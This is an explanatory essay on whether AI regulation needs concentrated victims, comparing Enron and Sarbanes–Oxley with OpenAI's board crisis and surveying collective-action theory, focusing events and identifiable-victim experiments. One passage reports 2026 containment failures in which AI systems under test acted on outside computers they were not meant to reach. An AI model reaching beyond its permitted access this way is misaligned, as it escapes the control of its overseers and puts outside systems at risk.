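# Whether AI governance crises lack the concentrated victims that drove past reforms

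## The claim that reform needs victims, and what it means

Political scientists have long asked whether governments regulate an industry only after it has hurt people, and people who want laws on artificial intelligence (AI) now ask the same about AI. One comparison is with Enron, an American energy company that collapsed less than a year before Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, a federal law on corporate accounting and auditing. In its simplest form, the claim is that a fight inside an AI company does not ruin employees and investors as Enron's collapse did, so lawmakers will not act.

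Enron's executives had hidden billions of dollars of debt in shell companies. The share price fell from a high of $90.75 in August 2000 to under $1 by the end of November 2001, and the company filed for bankruptcy on 2 December. Employees and shareholders lost billions in pensions and stock, and recovered only part of it in court.

The AI case in the comparison is the dismissal of Sam Altman as chief executive of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. OpenAI (2023) announced on 17 November that its nonprofit board had dismissed him for not being "consistently candid" with the directors. PBS reported that the board refused to give specific reasons. By the following Tuesday, Altman had an agreement to return under a new board. This was an AI governance crisis, meaning a public failure in how people run or control an AI company, but nobody lost their retirement savings because of it.

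Helen Toner, who sat on the board that dismissed Altman, has said that many people in AI safety find the political will missing and worry that it will take "some kind of chernobyl accident" to create it. In the same remarks, which appear in Grabien's *Fmr. OpenAI Member Helen Toner on AI Regulation from Congress*, she hoped that incidents in which no one got hurt might be enough. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told NDTV that only a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl would jolt world leaders into acting. But Chernobyl is an awkward model for the claim that reform needs victims, because it killed a few dozen identifiable people and exposed many more to radiation whose effect on any one of them is very hard to prove.

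An earlier version of the claim comes from scholarship on financial regulation. Securities laws seem to pass only after crashes, a pattern that commentators trace back to the South Sea Bubble of 1720. In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, the American law professor John Coffee (2012) explains the pattern with the economist Mancur Olson's idea of a latent group, a large group with a shared interest that fails to organise because each member gains little by acting. Investors are such a group, and in ordinary times the smaller, richer and better organised financial industry beats them, until a crisis interrupts its dominance.

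Some comparisons between Enron and AI companies don't depend on victims. The preprint *Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026) bases its comparison on self-reporting: AI developers report on their own products' abilities and safety without independent checks, much as companies before 2002 reported on their own finances. The preprint is about whether a law like Sarbanes-Oxley would fit the AI industry, so a reader can accept the comparison and still think that no one will pass such a law without concentrated victims.

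### Who gets hurt, and when

Concentrated victims are people who can be named and counted, and who each suffered a large loss from the same event. Enron's employees fit this definition exactly. The nearest example in AI is the parents who have sued chatbot companies after a child's death. They can be named and their losses are large, but each death was a separate event.

Diffuse harm is harm spread over so many people that few of them notice it or can prove their share. With AI-powered mass surveillance, for example, everyone watched loses some privacy, but hardly anyone could prove in court how much. Some diffuse harms are noticed more than others. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* lists surveillance, job loss and cyberattacks among the public's relatively high-ranking worries about AI, and quotes a campaigner who calls such issues "the things that people are feeling right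 now". People can feel a harm without being able to prove their share of it. A job applicant who never gets an interview, for instance, will have trouble showing that a model was the reason.

Prospective harm is predicted harm that has not happened, such as an attack on a power grid planned with an AI model's help. Critics call it speculative. Bolt (2026), in *AI Regulation Has a Fundamental Problem*, objects that lawmakers regulate AI based on predictions rather than practical effects. One reply is that governments already put numbers on hypothetical losses. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the federal government has for years required insurers to price terrorist attacks that have not occurred, and wants the same done for the most severe AI risks. Another reply is that companies may hold the evidence of harm. *The California Report on Frontier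 AI Policy* (2025), which covers the most capable general-purpose models of the day, describes how oil and tobacco companies misrepresented critical data when policy was open to change. It adds that AI companies do not necessarily have the same motives.

Both replies bear on whether prospective harm is a good reason to pass a law, but they do less to show that it leads legislatures to pass one. Lawmakers can learn from an estimate how much is at stake, but an estimate doesn't give them a victim who can testify.

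### Events that focus attention, and people who wait for them

A focusing event is a sudden, harmful or alarming event that the public and lawmakers learn of at the same time and that puts an issue on the agenda. The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term in 1984 and used it loosely, for disasters but also for powerful symbols and a policymaker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland, who has done the most to narrow the definition, thought this too broad and said so again in a 2018 workshop paper. His earlier book, *After Disaster*, drew on earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents.

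*Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change* (Petridou, Sparf and colleagues, 2024) reproduces Birkland's 1997 definition, which requires an event to be sudden and relatively rare, and policymakers and the public to learn of it almost simultaneously. The event must do harm or reveal "the possibility of potentially greater future harms". That actual or possible harm must be of a kind that falls, or could fall, on a particular place or community. The definition therefore does not require victims, and a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did little or none, can qualify. It excludes harm that builds slowly and falls on everyone.

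An event that the definition excludes can still shape the agenda. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, tested the COVID-19 pandemic when it had killed more than two million people. The pandemic did not meet the definition, because it was neither sudden nor confined to one place, yet it had a profound effect on what Congress and the press discussed.

Birkland calls these events *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand which ones will focus attention. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) summarises the factors Birkland found to matter: existing public interest in the subject, clarity about the event's causes and harms, and organised groups ready to take it up. OpenAI's board fight was sudden and rare, and everyone heard of it at the same time. But its causes and harms were unclear, because the directors would not say why they had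 acted, and whether the fight had revealed some future danger depended on their reasons.

Kingdon also introduced the idea of the policy entrepreneur, a person who promotes a ready-made proposal and waits for a chance to get it adopted. In Kingdon's account, three things develop mostly independently in politics: problems that people want solved, proposals that specialists have worked out, and the political mood, including who holds office. Occasionally they meet, often because of a crisis, and open what Kingdon calls a policy window, a short time in which a proposal can be adopted. The entrepreneur tries to join a proposal to a problem while the window is open, so, as Petridou and colleagues stress, the solution has to exist before the entrepreneur draws attention to the problem.

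People were already pushing for AI reforms in 2026. That summer there were several containment failures, in which AI systems under test acted on outside computers they were not meant to reach. At a panel on these incidents, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, called for mandatory incident reporting "in place before the next major incident". An August opinion piece in Fortune (2026) used the lab incidents to promote the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress under which licensed outside experts would check whether AI companies' safety measures work. It argued that public companies do not audit themselves, a point that recalls Enron, though the lab incidents had no victims like Enron's. Both proposals came without waiting for casualties, but that does not show that either will succeed.

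### Four versions of the claim

People who say that reform needs victims may mean any of four things, and evidence against one can leave the others standing.

The strictest version of the claim is that major reform cannot happen without concentrated victims. Coffee's *The political economy of Dodd-Frank* comes close to this when it argues that comprehensive financial reform comes "only after a catastrophic market collapse", with the laws of 1933 and 1934, Sarbanes–Oxley and the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 as the American cases. A single law of comparable weight, passed before anyone had suffered a large and countable loss, would refute this version. Since a defender of the claim could dismiss every law without victims as minor, it is better to decide in advance what counts as comparable. Sarbanes–Oxley put binding duties on companies and their auditors and raised the penalties for destroying or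 falsifying records, so a fair counterexample would have to bind private companies too.

The separate claim that victims are *sufficient* for reform is, taken strictly, false, because some disasters have many victims and lead to no law. DeLeo and colleagues point to school shootings, which win attention and time on the agenda but do not often lead to a change of policy. They attribute this to rival policy entrepreneurs, who flood the debate on a bitterly contested issue with different accounts of the problem and its solution, partly to crowd one another out. An AI disaster with many deaths would therefore not guarantee a law.

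Many who make the claim probably mean only that victims make a law more likely or bring it sooner. No single case can refute that. Refuting it would require comparing many alarming events, some with victims and some without, and finding that laws followed both kinds equally often and equally fast. Lists like Coffee's can't provide this comparison, because they start from the laws and look back for the crash, so they omit crashes that led to no law. Individual cases can at least show that an event contributed to a law. Congress had long been deadlocked over oil pollution when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska in 1989, and the Oil Pollution Act followed in 1990. It is harder to say how much victims contributed, since the spill's human losses were mostly lost livelihoods in fishing towns. DeLeo and colleagues also cite research finding that one-off events tend not to create an opportunity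 for reform, and that experience of the same problem has to build up first.

The last version of the claim is that victims determine the law's *content*. It would fail if the main provisions predated the event or dealt with matters that played no part in the victims' losses. There is some reason to expect this. *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, a critique of laws passed in a crisis, describes legislators adopting "off-the-rack solutions" because they feel they must act quickly. If that is the usual pattern, the text comes from whoever already had a draft. Coffee gives the public a little more influence and sees hints of a wish for retribution in each of the big financial statutes. For AI, this version may matter most in practice. If it holds, deaths linked to chatbots would lead to rules about chatbots and children but would leave the control of AI companies largely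 unchanged.

All four versions of the claim fit the two cases that make it attractive, Enron and the OpenAI board fight. Enron had victims and was followed by the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, while the board fight had neither comparable victims nor a comparable law. Both cases also fit the view that the victims made no difference, so comparing them doesn't show which view is correct.

### From loss to law

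The claim rests on a supposed sequence of events in which someone suffers a loss, those affected organise, the public and lawmakers notice, and a bill passes. People who think AI crises cannot produce laws think the first step, the loss, is missing. But each later step can also fail, and it may be possible to skip some.

In Coffee's account, investors are dispersed even when they have lost heavily, but a crisis encourages "political entrepreneurs" to take on the cost of organising them, so the losers need not organise themselves. This leaves open whether such outsiders could also rally people who fear a loss but have not yet suffered one.

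The evidence so far is discouraging for those who try to get the public's attention by warning of catastrophe. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 respondents. They conclude that messages about human extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation, and that concern rises when messages focus on harms close to people's own lives, such as lost jobs or damage to mental health. Several of the researchers work for advocacy and campaign organisations, which gives them both experience in campaigning and a stake in it. They measured responses to messages, not votes or calls to Congress. Public attention also carries over to lawmakers unevenly. Signé reports a 2024 study by Schiff, who found that public discussion of AI on social media led lawmakers' attention when it concerned the economy, but not when it concerned ethics.

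Kingdon's theory was about how issues reach the agenda, and later scholars had to explain why so many go no further. One answer in Signé's survey splits the process into two windows. In the first, a problem is matched with a proposal. In the second, the proposal has to win enough party support and get past anyone with the power to block it, and sympathy for victims may count for much less there. Coffee argues that even after a law passes, the industry regains its advantage once the crisis fades, so regulators apply the law half-heartedly, enforcement weakens, and legislators eventually cut it back.

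## Why people with large losses organise and others do not

Most people who lose money through a company's misconduct never campaign for a new law, even when a law would leave all of them better off. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that this is how sensible people behave. He held that the members of a large group can all want the same thing, agree on how to get it and still do nothing, whereas many scholars of the time took it for granted that a group with a common interest would act on it, as a single person would.

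Stricter auditing is what economists call a collective good, because once it exists, it is not feasible to exclude any investor from the benefit. A shareholder who ignored the campaign for it gains as much per share as one who spent a year on it. Each shareholder therefore weighs all the time and money they would spend against their own small part of the result, and in a large group one more letter or donation makes no noticeable difference. Each is better off letting others do the work, which is called free riding, but if everyone does this there is no campaign. Olson uses taxation to show that goodwill rarely solves the problem. Patriotism is about as strong as any loyalty an organisation enjoys, yet no major modern state has been able to fund itself through voluntary contributions.

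Small groups are better at organising. Sometimes one member gains so much from a shared benefit that they would provide it alone, and Olson calls such a group "privileged". In a somewhat larger group, nobody would do that, but members can still see who is shirking, so they may or may not cooperate. A latent group is too large for members to see who is shirking. Each member also gets a smaller share of any gain, and the group is harder to organise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes a partial solution, in which a subgroup may gain enough to provide the benefit for everybody. But members of the subgroup can also free ride on one another, and they can't punish outsiders by stopping work without hurting themselves.

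### The condition for one person to act

The argument fits in one line. A self-interested person joins a campaign if

p × s > c

where s is the person's own stake, meaning what the reform would be worth to them, p is the change that their effort makes to the chance of reform, and c is what the effort costs them. The notation is not Olson's. He compares what a member would gain from a collective good with the cost of buying it outright, which amounts to setting p at 1.

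The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a company's misconduct costs people $1 billion in total, and a reform would pay all of it back. Each person who campaigns spends $20 worth of time and raises the chance of reform by one in a thousand.

| Who lost the $1 billion | Stake of each person (s) | Expected gain from acting (p × s) | Cost (c) | Does the person act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 employees | $50,000 | $50 | $20 | Yes |
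| 100 million customers | $10 | 1 cent | $20 | No |

The total loss is the same in both rows. With these figures, campaigning is worthwhile only for a person who stands to lose more than $20,000, so people campaign only if the loss falls on fewer than 50,000 of them. Raising p would not make it worthwhile for the customers, because even one whose letter was certain to bring about the reform would spend $20 to recover $10.

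The example overstates the employees' incentive to write, though. One letter seldom changes the odds by as much as one in a thousand, and if it changes them by one in ten thousand, each employee expects to gain only $5 and does not write either. By Olson's definition, a group of 20,000 people is also latent. The employees' advantage may come less from their losses than from already having a union or a staff association, because somebody has already done the work of organising them.

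The imaginary reform also repays the loss, whereas most regulation makes the next loss less likely. A retired employee whose savings are gone has little left to protect, so if the formula is read strictly, they have less reason to lobby for better rules than someone whose savings are still at risk. If people in that position campaign anyway, they may be hoping for compensation, or they may be angry or want to spare others. The formula doesn't include anger or concern for others, so the theory explains less about victims than people who cite it tend to assume.

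Olson did not think a large stake was enough to make people organise. His "forgotten groups" included migrant farm labourers, who had urgent interests in common but no lobby. Similarly, he argued that the typical shareholder in a large company has no incentive to challenge the management, "however inept or corrupt it might be", a description that would have fitted Enron's investors well.

Olson argued that the large groups that do organise rely on selective incentives, which are rewards only for those who contribute or penalties only for those who don't. American farm organisations ran insurance companies that normally sold only to members, so farmers joined for the insurance and their dues paid for lobbying as a by-product. In a 1971 appendix, he considered whether a leader, a "political entrepreneur", could organise a latent group instead. He thought that asking for voluntary contributions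 would not work and that the leader would have to invent selective incentives.

Olson accepted one exception, raised by the economist Richard Wagner. A politician looking for votes may take up the cause of people who have no organisation, because voting takes them almost no effort. Olson quotes Samuel Johnson's remark that the English of the eighteenth century would not give twenty shillings to bring back the exiled Stuart kings, but would favour it by twenty to one if a vote could do it. Olson still thought organised groups do better. But the exception means that a law can pass even if its beneficiaries never had enough at stake to organise.

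### Who pays and who gains

Olson's theory is mostly about the people who want something from government. James Q. Wilson, a political scientist at Harvard, also looked at who would bear the costs. In the late 1970s he sent students to study government agencies and test economists' theories of regulation, according to Contemporary Thinkers' page on his 1980 book, *The Politics of Regulation*. The main one was the "capture" theory, which holds that regulators end up serving the industry they oversee. Wilson thought that theory misguided, and his book sorted policies by how widely their costs and benefits fall. *Models of Regulation* (DeLong 1982), a review of the book, sets out the four types. The examples in the table are standard ones.

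| | A few people gain | Nearly everyone gains |
|---|---|---|
| **A few people pay** | Interest-group politics: labour law, with unions against employers | Entrepreneurial politics: car safety standards |
| **Nearly everyone pays** | Client politics: a subsidy for dairy farmers | Majoritarian politics: state pensions |

Rules for frontier AI seem to belong with car safety. If a government requires safety tests for the most capable models, a handful of developers pay for them and everyone gets the protection. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a rule would cost five developers $1 billion in total, or $200 million each. If one developer's lobbying shifts the odds by only one in a thousand, it is worth $200,000 to that developer. A real developer's lobbying probably shifts the odds much further than a citizen's letter does. Five companies are also few enough to notice if one of them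 isn't helping.

Given these numbers, it is surprising that entrepreneurial laws ever pass. In the closing chapter of his book, Wilson argues that they need a skilled entrepreneur to stand in for the public, who benefit from the law but may do very little to get it passed. This person stirs up feelings that people already have, by exposing a scandal or using a crisis, and puts the bill's opponents on the defensive by presenting them as a danger to health or life. Tying the bill to something almost nobody opposes, such as clean air, also helps. Wilson's model was Ralph Nader, the lawyer whose campaign against unsafe cars preceded the American car safety law of 1966.

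Wilson's account therefore requires public anger, and concentrated victims are only one source of it. A scandal may be enough to provoke it. In the Niskanen Center interview *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy*, the political scientists Pepper Culpepper and Taeku Lee argue that corporate scandals can often mobilise the public against big business. Efforts to turn that mobilisation into policy have had mixed results, especially in the United States.

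AI is hard to place in the table at all. DeLong reports an objection from the legal scholar Peter Schuck, who asked what happens when, as is common, nobody knows how the costs and benefits will fall. AI is plainly such a case. Someone who expects safety rules to delay useful medicines and cheaper services thinks nearly everyone would bear the costs. Someone who suspects that licences would protect the largest developers from smaller rivals sees client politics, in which the public bears the costs of a favour to a few companies. Opponents of an AI bill can therefore deny that its costs fall on a few firms, and nobody can settle the dispute by counting losses, as one could after a bankruptcy.

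### Coffee's cycle

Investors have some representatives in ordinary years, such as pension funds, unions and the lawyers who sue on their behalf. But according to Coffee, the political entrepreneurs who organise the rest get involved only in a crisis. The formula suggests that this is because a crisis lowers c, as newspapers spread the facts free of charge, and raises p, as legislators who fear angry voters are easier to sway. An entrepreneur, whether a senator or a campaigner, may also stand to gain votes or reputation, which the ordinary investor does not.

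None of these advantages lasts, so regulation rises and then falls, a pattern Coffee calls the "Regulatory Sine Curve". Coffee (2018) returned to it in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* to explain why Congress and regulators had cut back Dodd–Frank so quickly. The main American banking and securities laws that followed the crash of 1929 stayed largely untouched until the 1980s, while Dodd–Frank went a few years at most before being cut back. Regulators never adopted its planned limits on bankers' incentive pay, and Congress raised the asset threshold for the strictest bank supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion. Coffee concedes that some trimming made sense and that $50 billion was probably too low.

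Coffee attributes part of the difference in speed to villains. The crash of 1929 produced vivid ones, and the new laws dealt with the kind of conduct they had engaged in. In 2008 the danger was systemic risk, the chance that one large bank's failure would bring down others, and the public had little idea whom to blame. Coffee writes that nobody could conceivably have called for the repeal of mutual fund regulation after Bernie Madoff's Ponzi scheme, but a bank could lobby quietly over the definition of a "systemically important" institution without the public caring. Preventing systemic risk also makes credit harder to get, which borrowers dislike. Even investors' usual representatives may side with the industry on this, so Coffee calls the prevention of systemic risk a "political orphan".

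The danger of an AI catastrophe looks more like systemic risk than like fraud. Protection against it is abstract and may restrict products that people enjoy using. If Coffee is right about villains, an AI law passed after a disaster would last longer when the disaster had an obvious culprit and the law banned what the culprit had done. Having many victims would not guarantee that the law lasted, as the 2008 crisis showed.

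Coffee's cycle is open to dispute. *After Dodd-Frank*, a study of how regulators wrote the detailed rules on derivatives and financial stability, found that small advocacy groups did much better against the industry than existing theories predict. They kept attention on the reform's aims and contributed their own expertise, and together with other groups they stopped the industry from dominating as it had after earlier reforms. Both accounts may be right, because Coffee was also writing about later cutbacks, which the small groups may have slowed but been unable to stop.

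Evidence also suggests that the industry kept more influence during the crisis than the cycle implies. Taub (2014), in *Regulating in the Light*, recounts that the House of Representatives' version of Dodd–Frank made banks pay in advance into a fund for winding up giant firms that fail. After intense lobbying, the final law left out the fund, so the Treasury has to advance the money. *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* observes that crisis laws also tend to leave a great deal to regulators. This gives the industry a second chance to argue its case once the public has stopped watching. Taub proposes holding public hearings some years after such a law passes and inviting back the political entrepreneurs who fought for it.

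Europe is harder for the theory to explain. Banks there are also better organised than the public, yet Coffee found no comparable retreat from the rules adopted after 2008. He suggests that the European Union is slow both to tighten rules and to loosen them because no single party or election can take control of it. If so, the advantage of small groups cannot by itself produce the cycle, and how quickly American reforms come and go depends partly on American institutions.

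### Adding a probability for AI

People sometimes run Olson's argument on AI as if the public were the 100 million customers with $10 each at stake. For some diffuse harms, such as a slight loss of privacy, that may be accurate. It is wrong for a catastrophe, in which a very large number of people could each lose their health, their livelihood or their life. The stakes are as large as any concentrated victim's, but the harm is prospective, so the formula needs another term:

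p × q × s > c

Here q is the person's estimate of the probability that the catastrophe would happen without the reform but not with it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each of 100 million people would count the catastrophe as a loss of $1 million, and that campaigning still costs $20.

Suppose one person could bring about the reform alone, so that p is 1. Even if they put q at only 1 per cent, acting is worth $10,000 to them, and they act at once. The customer with $10 at stake would not have acted even if p were 1, so something other than small stakes holds people back in the AI case.

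If p is again one in a thousand, acting is worth $10 when q is 1 per cent, and the person stays at home. When q is 10 per cent, acting is worth $100 and they join in. The dividing line is 2 per cent, so two people with identical stakes can behave differently because they disagree about a small probability that nobody can measure. An Enron employee who had already lost a pension, by contrast, knew the harm was real.

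Finally, let p be one in a million, which is more realistic for a single citizen of a large country. Even someone who is certain that the catastrophe is coming, and that the reform would stop it, now expects to gain $1 by spending $20. If all 100 million people spent the $20, the campaign would cost $2 billion, and at a q of 1 per cent the reform would be worth $1 trillion to them. Each person would still do better by free riding on the others' spending.

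In a footnote on utopian movements, Olson noted that if a benefit is incalculably large or infinite, even a minuscule increase in its probability can be worth a person's effort, including in a large group. Some people consider avoiding human extinction a benefit of that size. But Olson doubted that this was the best way to explain utopian groups, and most people don't behave as though their stake were infinite.

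Concern for others can make campaigning worthwhile even when a person's stake is finite. Suppose a person cares about each stranger's loss one-thousandth as much as about their own. With 100 million people at risk, the strangers' losses add $100 billion to the stake, and at a q of 1 per cent and a p of one in a million, acting is worth about $1,000. A slightly altruistic person should therefore campaign where a selfish one would not. Olson thought altruism too rare to matter much in economic life, and admitted that his theory gives little insight into philanthropic lobbies. This limits how well the theory applies to AI, because people who campaign about AI catastrophe often say they do so for everyone's sake, and donors can pay for work that the public will not organise itself to do.

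For everyone else, Olson's work suggests looking to organisations that already exist for other reasons. A union, a church or a parents' association has already organised its members and can add AI to its concerns. Bereaved parents who campaign against chatbot companies differ because their loss has already happened, so its probability, q, no longer affects their decision to organise.

An alarming event could also raise q for millions of people on the same day, even if it hurt no one. A near miss would be enough if people believed that harm had been close. Such an event would not reduce free riding, however, unless it also gave an entrepreneur a reason to act on the public's behalf.

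## Whether one named victim moves people more than many unnamed ones

Olson's theory leaves out sympathy, which many campaigners hope a victim will add. The economist Thomas Schelling gave this idea its best-known form in "The Life You Save May Be Your Own", a 1968 essay on what it is worth to prevent deaths. He distinguished an individual life, which belongs to a particular person whom others can picture, from a statistical life, which is one death more or fewer in a large population. People will send money for a six-year-old girl who needs an operation, Schelling wrote, but hardly anyone weeps on hearing that, without a new sales tax, hospitals will get worse and slightly more patients will die. The death of a particular person stirs up guilt, awe and a sense of responsibility, and "most of this awesomeness disappears when we deal with statistical death".

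Schelling's hospital patients are real people, but nobody can say which of them the tax would have saved. Most deaths that supporters of AI safety rules hope to prevent are statistical in the same way, while a child whose parents blame a chatbot is an identifiable individual. Psychologists use the term "identifiable victim effect" for the reported tendency to give more help to one named person than to unnamed or statistical people. Their usual example is "Baby Jessica", a toddler who received more than $700,000 from the public after she fell down a well in Texas in 1987.

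The public knew a good deal about Jessica, so her case can't show whether the details moved people or the mere fact that she was a particular child. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, tried to separate the two by asking people to donate to Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds houses for needy families. Some people read that the charity had already selected the family, and others that it would do so later. Neither group learned anything about the family, yet the first group gave more. This difference is close to the one between actual and prospective harm, because before an accident nobody knows who will be hurt.

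### The donation experiments

The best-known test is Small, Loewenstein and Slovic's *Sympathy and callousness* (2007). An experimenter approached 121 people sitting alone in a Pennsylvania university's student centre and paid each $5, in one-dollar bills, to fill in a survey about technology products. Each person then got a letter about the charity Save the Children and an envelope in which they could donate as much of the $5 as they liked.

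One version of the letter contained statistics, such as that food shortages affected more than three million children in Malawi and that 11 million people in Ethiopia needed food immediately. The other had a photograph and a short description of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali who faced severe hunger. People who read the statistics gave $1.17 on average, and people who read about Rokia gave $2.83.

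Half of the participants had first read a short lesson on the effect, with Baby Jessica as the example. The lesson nearly closed the gap, but only by making people less generous to Rokia. Those who had read it gave $1.36 to Rokia and $1.26 in response to the statistics. In another of the team's studies, with 159 people, those shown only Rokia gave $2.38, those shown only the statistics gave $1.14, and those shown both gave $1.43. If people generally respond this way, a campaigner who introduces a bereaved parent weakens the appeal by adding how many other families are at risk.

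Small and colleagues think that a particular person triggers an immediate feeling, which calculation can dampen but can't create. In their last study, with 165 people, those who had just done some arithmetic gave less to Rokia than those who had just described their feelings. Which exercise they did made no difference to what people gave in response to the statistics.

There were reasons to be cautious about the original results. The Rokia letter differed from the other in several ways at once, with a photograph, a single child and a promise that the money would go to her. In the first study, only about 30 people read each combination of letter and lesson, so a few generous donors could have raised a group's average donation a lot. Across the last study as a whole, Rokia did not receive significantly more than the statistical victims.

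### How much of the effect survives

Lee and Feeley (2016) pooled 41 comparisons from 13 articles, including the Rokia experiments. They found an average correlation of 0.05 between seeing an identified victim and helping, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.003 to 0.10. That is about a tenth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely donations vary. The standard deviation in the first Rokia study was roughly $2, so an effect of this size would raise the average donation by about 20 cents, compared with the $1.66 gap found in that study.

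The average also combined a correlation of 0.10 between identification and helping for single victims with one of −0.09 for groups. Identifying a group therefore seemed, if anything, to reduce help, although the confidence interval just reached zero. Concentrated victims usually come in groups, as Enron's thousands of identifiable employees did, and nothing in Lee and Feeley's figures suggests that a list of their names would win more sympathy than a total. *Helping one or helping many*, a meta-analysis covering 13,259 participants, also found that larger groups of victims attract less help than one person with the same needs. A campaigner who wanted to use the effect would have to choose one employee and keep the rest in the background.

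Even a correlation of 0.05 now looks too high. Maier and colleagues (2023) reanalysed Lee and Feeley's data with a method that allows for publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than null ones. They estimated a correlation of 0.002, with an interval from 0 to 0.004, and found the data about 15 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. The largest studies in the collection had already pointed to a smaller effect, including one with 12,802 participants that found a correlation of 0.004.

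Maier and colleagues also ran a preregistered version of the Rokia experiment and found no effect. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this as the only replication attempt and records it as failed. Identifying the victim explained 0.0 per cent of the variation in donations, and the upper end of the confidence interval was 0.3 per cent. In another well-known study, Kogut and Ritov asked 120 people about helping either one sick child or eight, with or without names and pictures, and reported that identification mattered when there was one child. A close replication with 1,835 Americans found no effect of naming the children, of their number, or of the two combined.

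One objection to both replications is that they asked about imaginary donations, whereas Small and colleagues gave people real banknotes. Lee and Feeley found a clearer effect when people donated real money, and when the victim was a photographed child in poverty who bore no blame. A small effect may therefore remain when people are asked directly for cash to help one such child. Otherwise the effect almost disappears, and the best estimate of the general effect is close to zero.

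The experiment with the already chosen family is a partial exception, because Lee and Feeley left that article out of their analysis on the grounds that its recipients did not meet their criteria for victims. People may therefore still care more about someone already harmed than about a future victim, even if a name and a photograph add little.

Victims may also matter to lawmakers for reasons unrelated to this effect. They can testify, as former Enron employees did, and reporters can film them.

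### Airtime and disaster relief

Worse disasters attract more reporters and also need more help, so it is hard to tell whether news coverage makes governments act. Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, addressed this problem by looking at what else was in the news. The Olympic Games take up time on the evening news but do not affect how much damage an earthquake abroad causes. If disasters during the Games receive less American relief than similar disasters at other times, the likely reason is that fewer Americans heard about them.

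Two storms in India illustrate the method. One killed 250 people when there was little competing news. The television networks covered it, and two days later the American ambassador declared it a disaster, which released relief money. About a year later, in May 1999, a storm killed 278 people on the day a student shot and wounded six classmates at a school near Atlanta. The networks covered the shooting and ignored the storm, and the United States government gave the storm's victims no relief.

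Eisensee and Strömberg examined 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. They looked at disasters during the Olympics, and they also measured how crowded each day's news was by the minutes a typical bulletin spent on its first three items. A disaster during the Olympics needed three times as many deaths as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of relief. A disaster when the news was most crowded needed about six times as many as one when it was quietest.

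News coverage affected relief more for some disasters than for others. The 2004 Indian Ocean earthquake would have drawn relief regardless, and many small landslides would have drawn none even if they had been covered. On average, coverage raised the chance of relief by at most about 16 percentage points. For disasters that the networks would cover only on a slow news day, the estimated increase was around 70 points, though with a wide margin of error.

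The networks also favoured some kinds of disaster, covering around 30 per cent of earthquakes and volcanic eruptions but fewer than 5 per cent of epidemics, droughts and food shortages. After controlling for the country, the date and the number of people affected, Eisensee and Strömberg calculated that a food shortage would have to kill 38,920 people, and a drought about 40,000, to attract the same expected coverage as a volcanic disaster that killed one. An African disaster needed 45 times as many deaths as a similar European one to attract the same coverage.

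These ratios are so large partly because the number of deaths had little effect on coverage. A tenfold rise in deaths increased a disaster's chance of coverage by only about ten percentage points. Since 38,920 is between four and five tenfold rises, it corresponds to a gap of roughly 46 percentage points in the chance of coverage between an eruption and a food shortage with equal death tolls. The data included only 38 food shortages, so the exact figure is less reliable than the direction of the difference.

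In more recent data from 466 news sources in 123 countries, Fetzer and Garg (2025) found that earthquakes, accidents and wildfires still get more attention than floods, droughts and extreme heat or cold. If newsrooms treat AI in the same way, a sudden incident at one company will get more coverage than the slow loss of jobs or privacy, whatever the total harm. That would favour focusing events, with or without a named victim. But coverage of natural disasters depended more on deaths than on the number of people injured, homeless or otherwise affected, so an AI incident that killed nobody might also get little coverage.

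### What state legislators clicked on

In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, who study AI policy at Purdue University, tested what catches lawmakers' attention. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes how they and a non-partisan AI think tank emailed all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States. Each legislator received one of six messages at random. Some messages told a story about AI, some gave expert information with fact sheets, and the rest, the control, only described the think tank. Each type had two versions, one stressing economic and geopolitical competition and the other stressing social and ethical consequences.

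The researchers counted a legislator as engaged if someone clicked a link in the email, or registered for or attended a webinar on AI. *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, the paper on the experiment, reports that expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent over the control group and stories by 34 per cent. The difference between the two was too small to conclude that stories work better. Both increases are relative, so if 10 per cent of the control group had engaged, 13.4 per cent of the group sent stories would have.

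One story in the experiment had a named victim, Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error. The other, about competition between the United States and China, had no victim. Legislators engaged with the ethical messages about as much as with the economic ones, so there is no sign that Williams's case gave the ethical side an advantage. However, the experiment did not cleanly test the effect of a named victim, because the two stories also differed in subject and the comparison of ethical with economic messages included the expert information.

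Schiff and Schiff also found more engagement in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions, and in states that had not yet legislated on AI. The second finding suggests that emails have the most effect on legislators who have yet to form a view. More legislators may have been in that position in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. *How new issues become polarized*, which draws on a survey of 129 state legislators and on debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois, describes early AI policymaking as apparently bipartisan and examines whether it will remain so. Once the parties have taken sides, a story may not win votes from both, even if legislators from both click on it.

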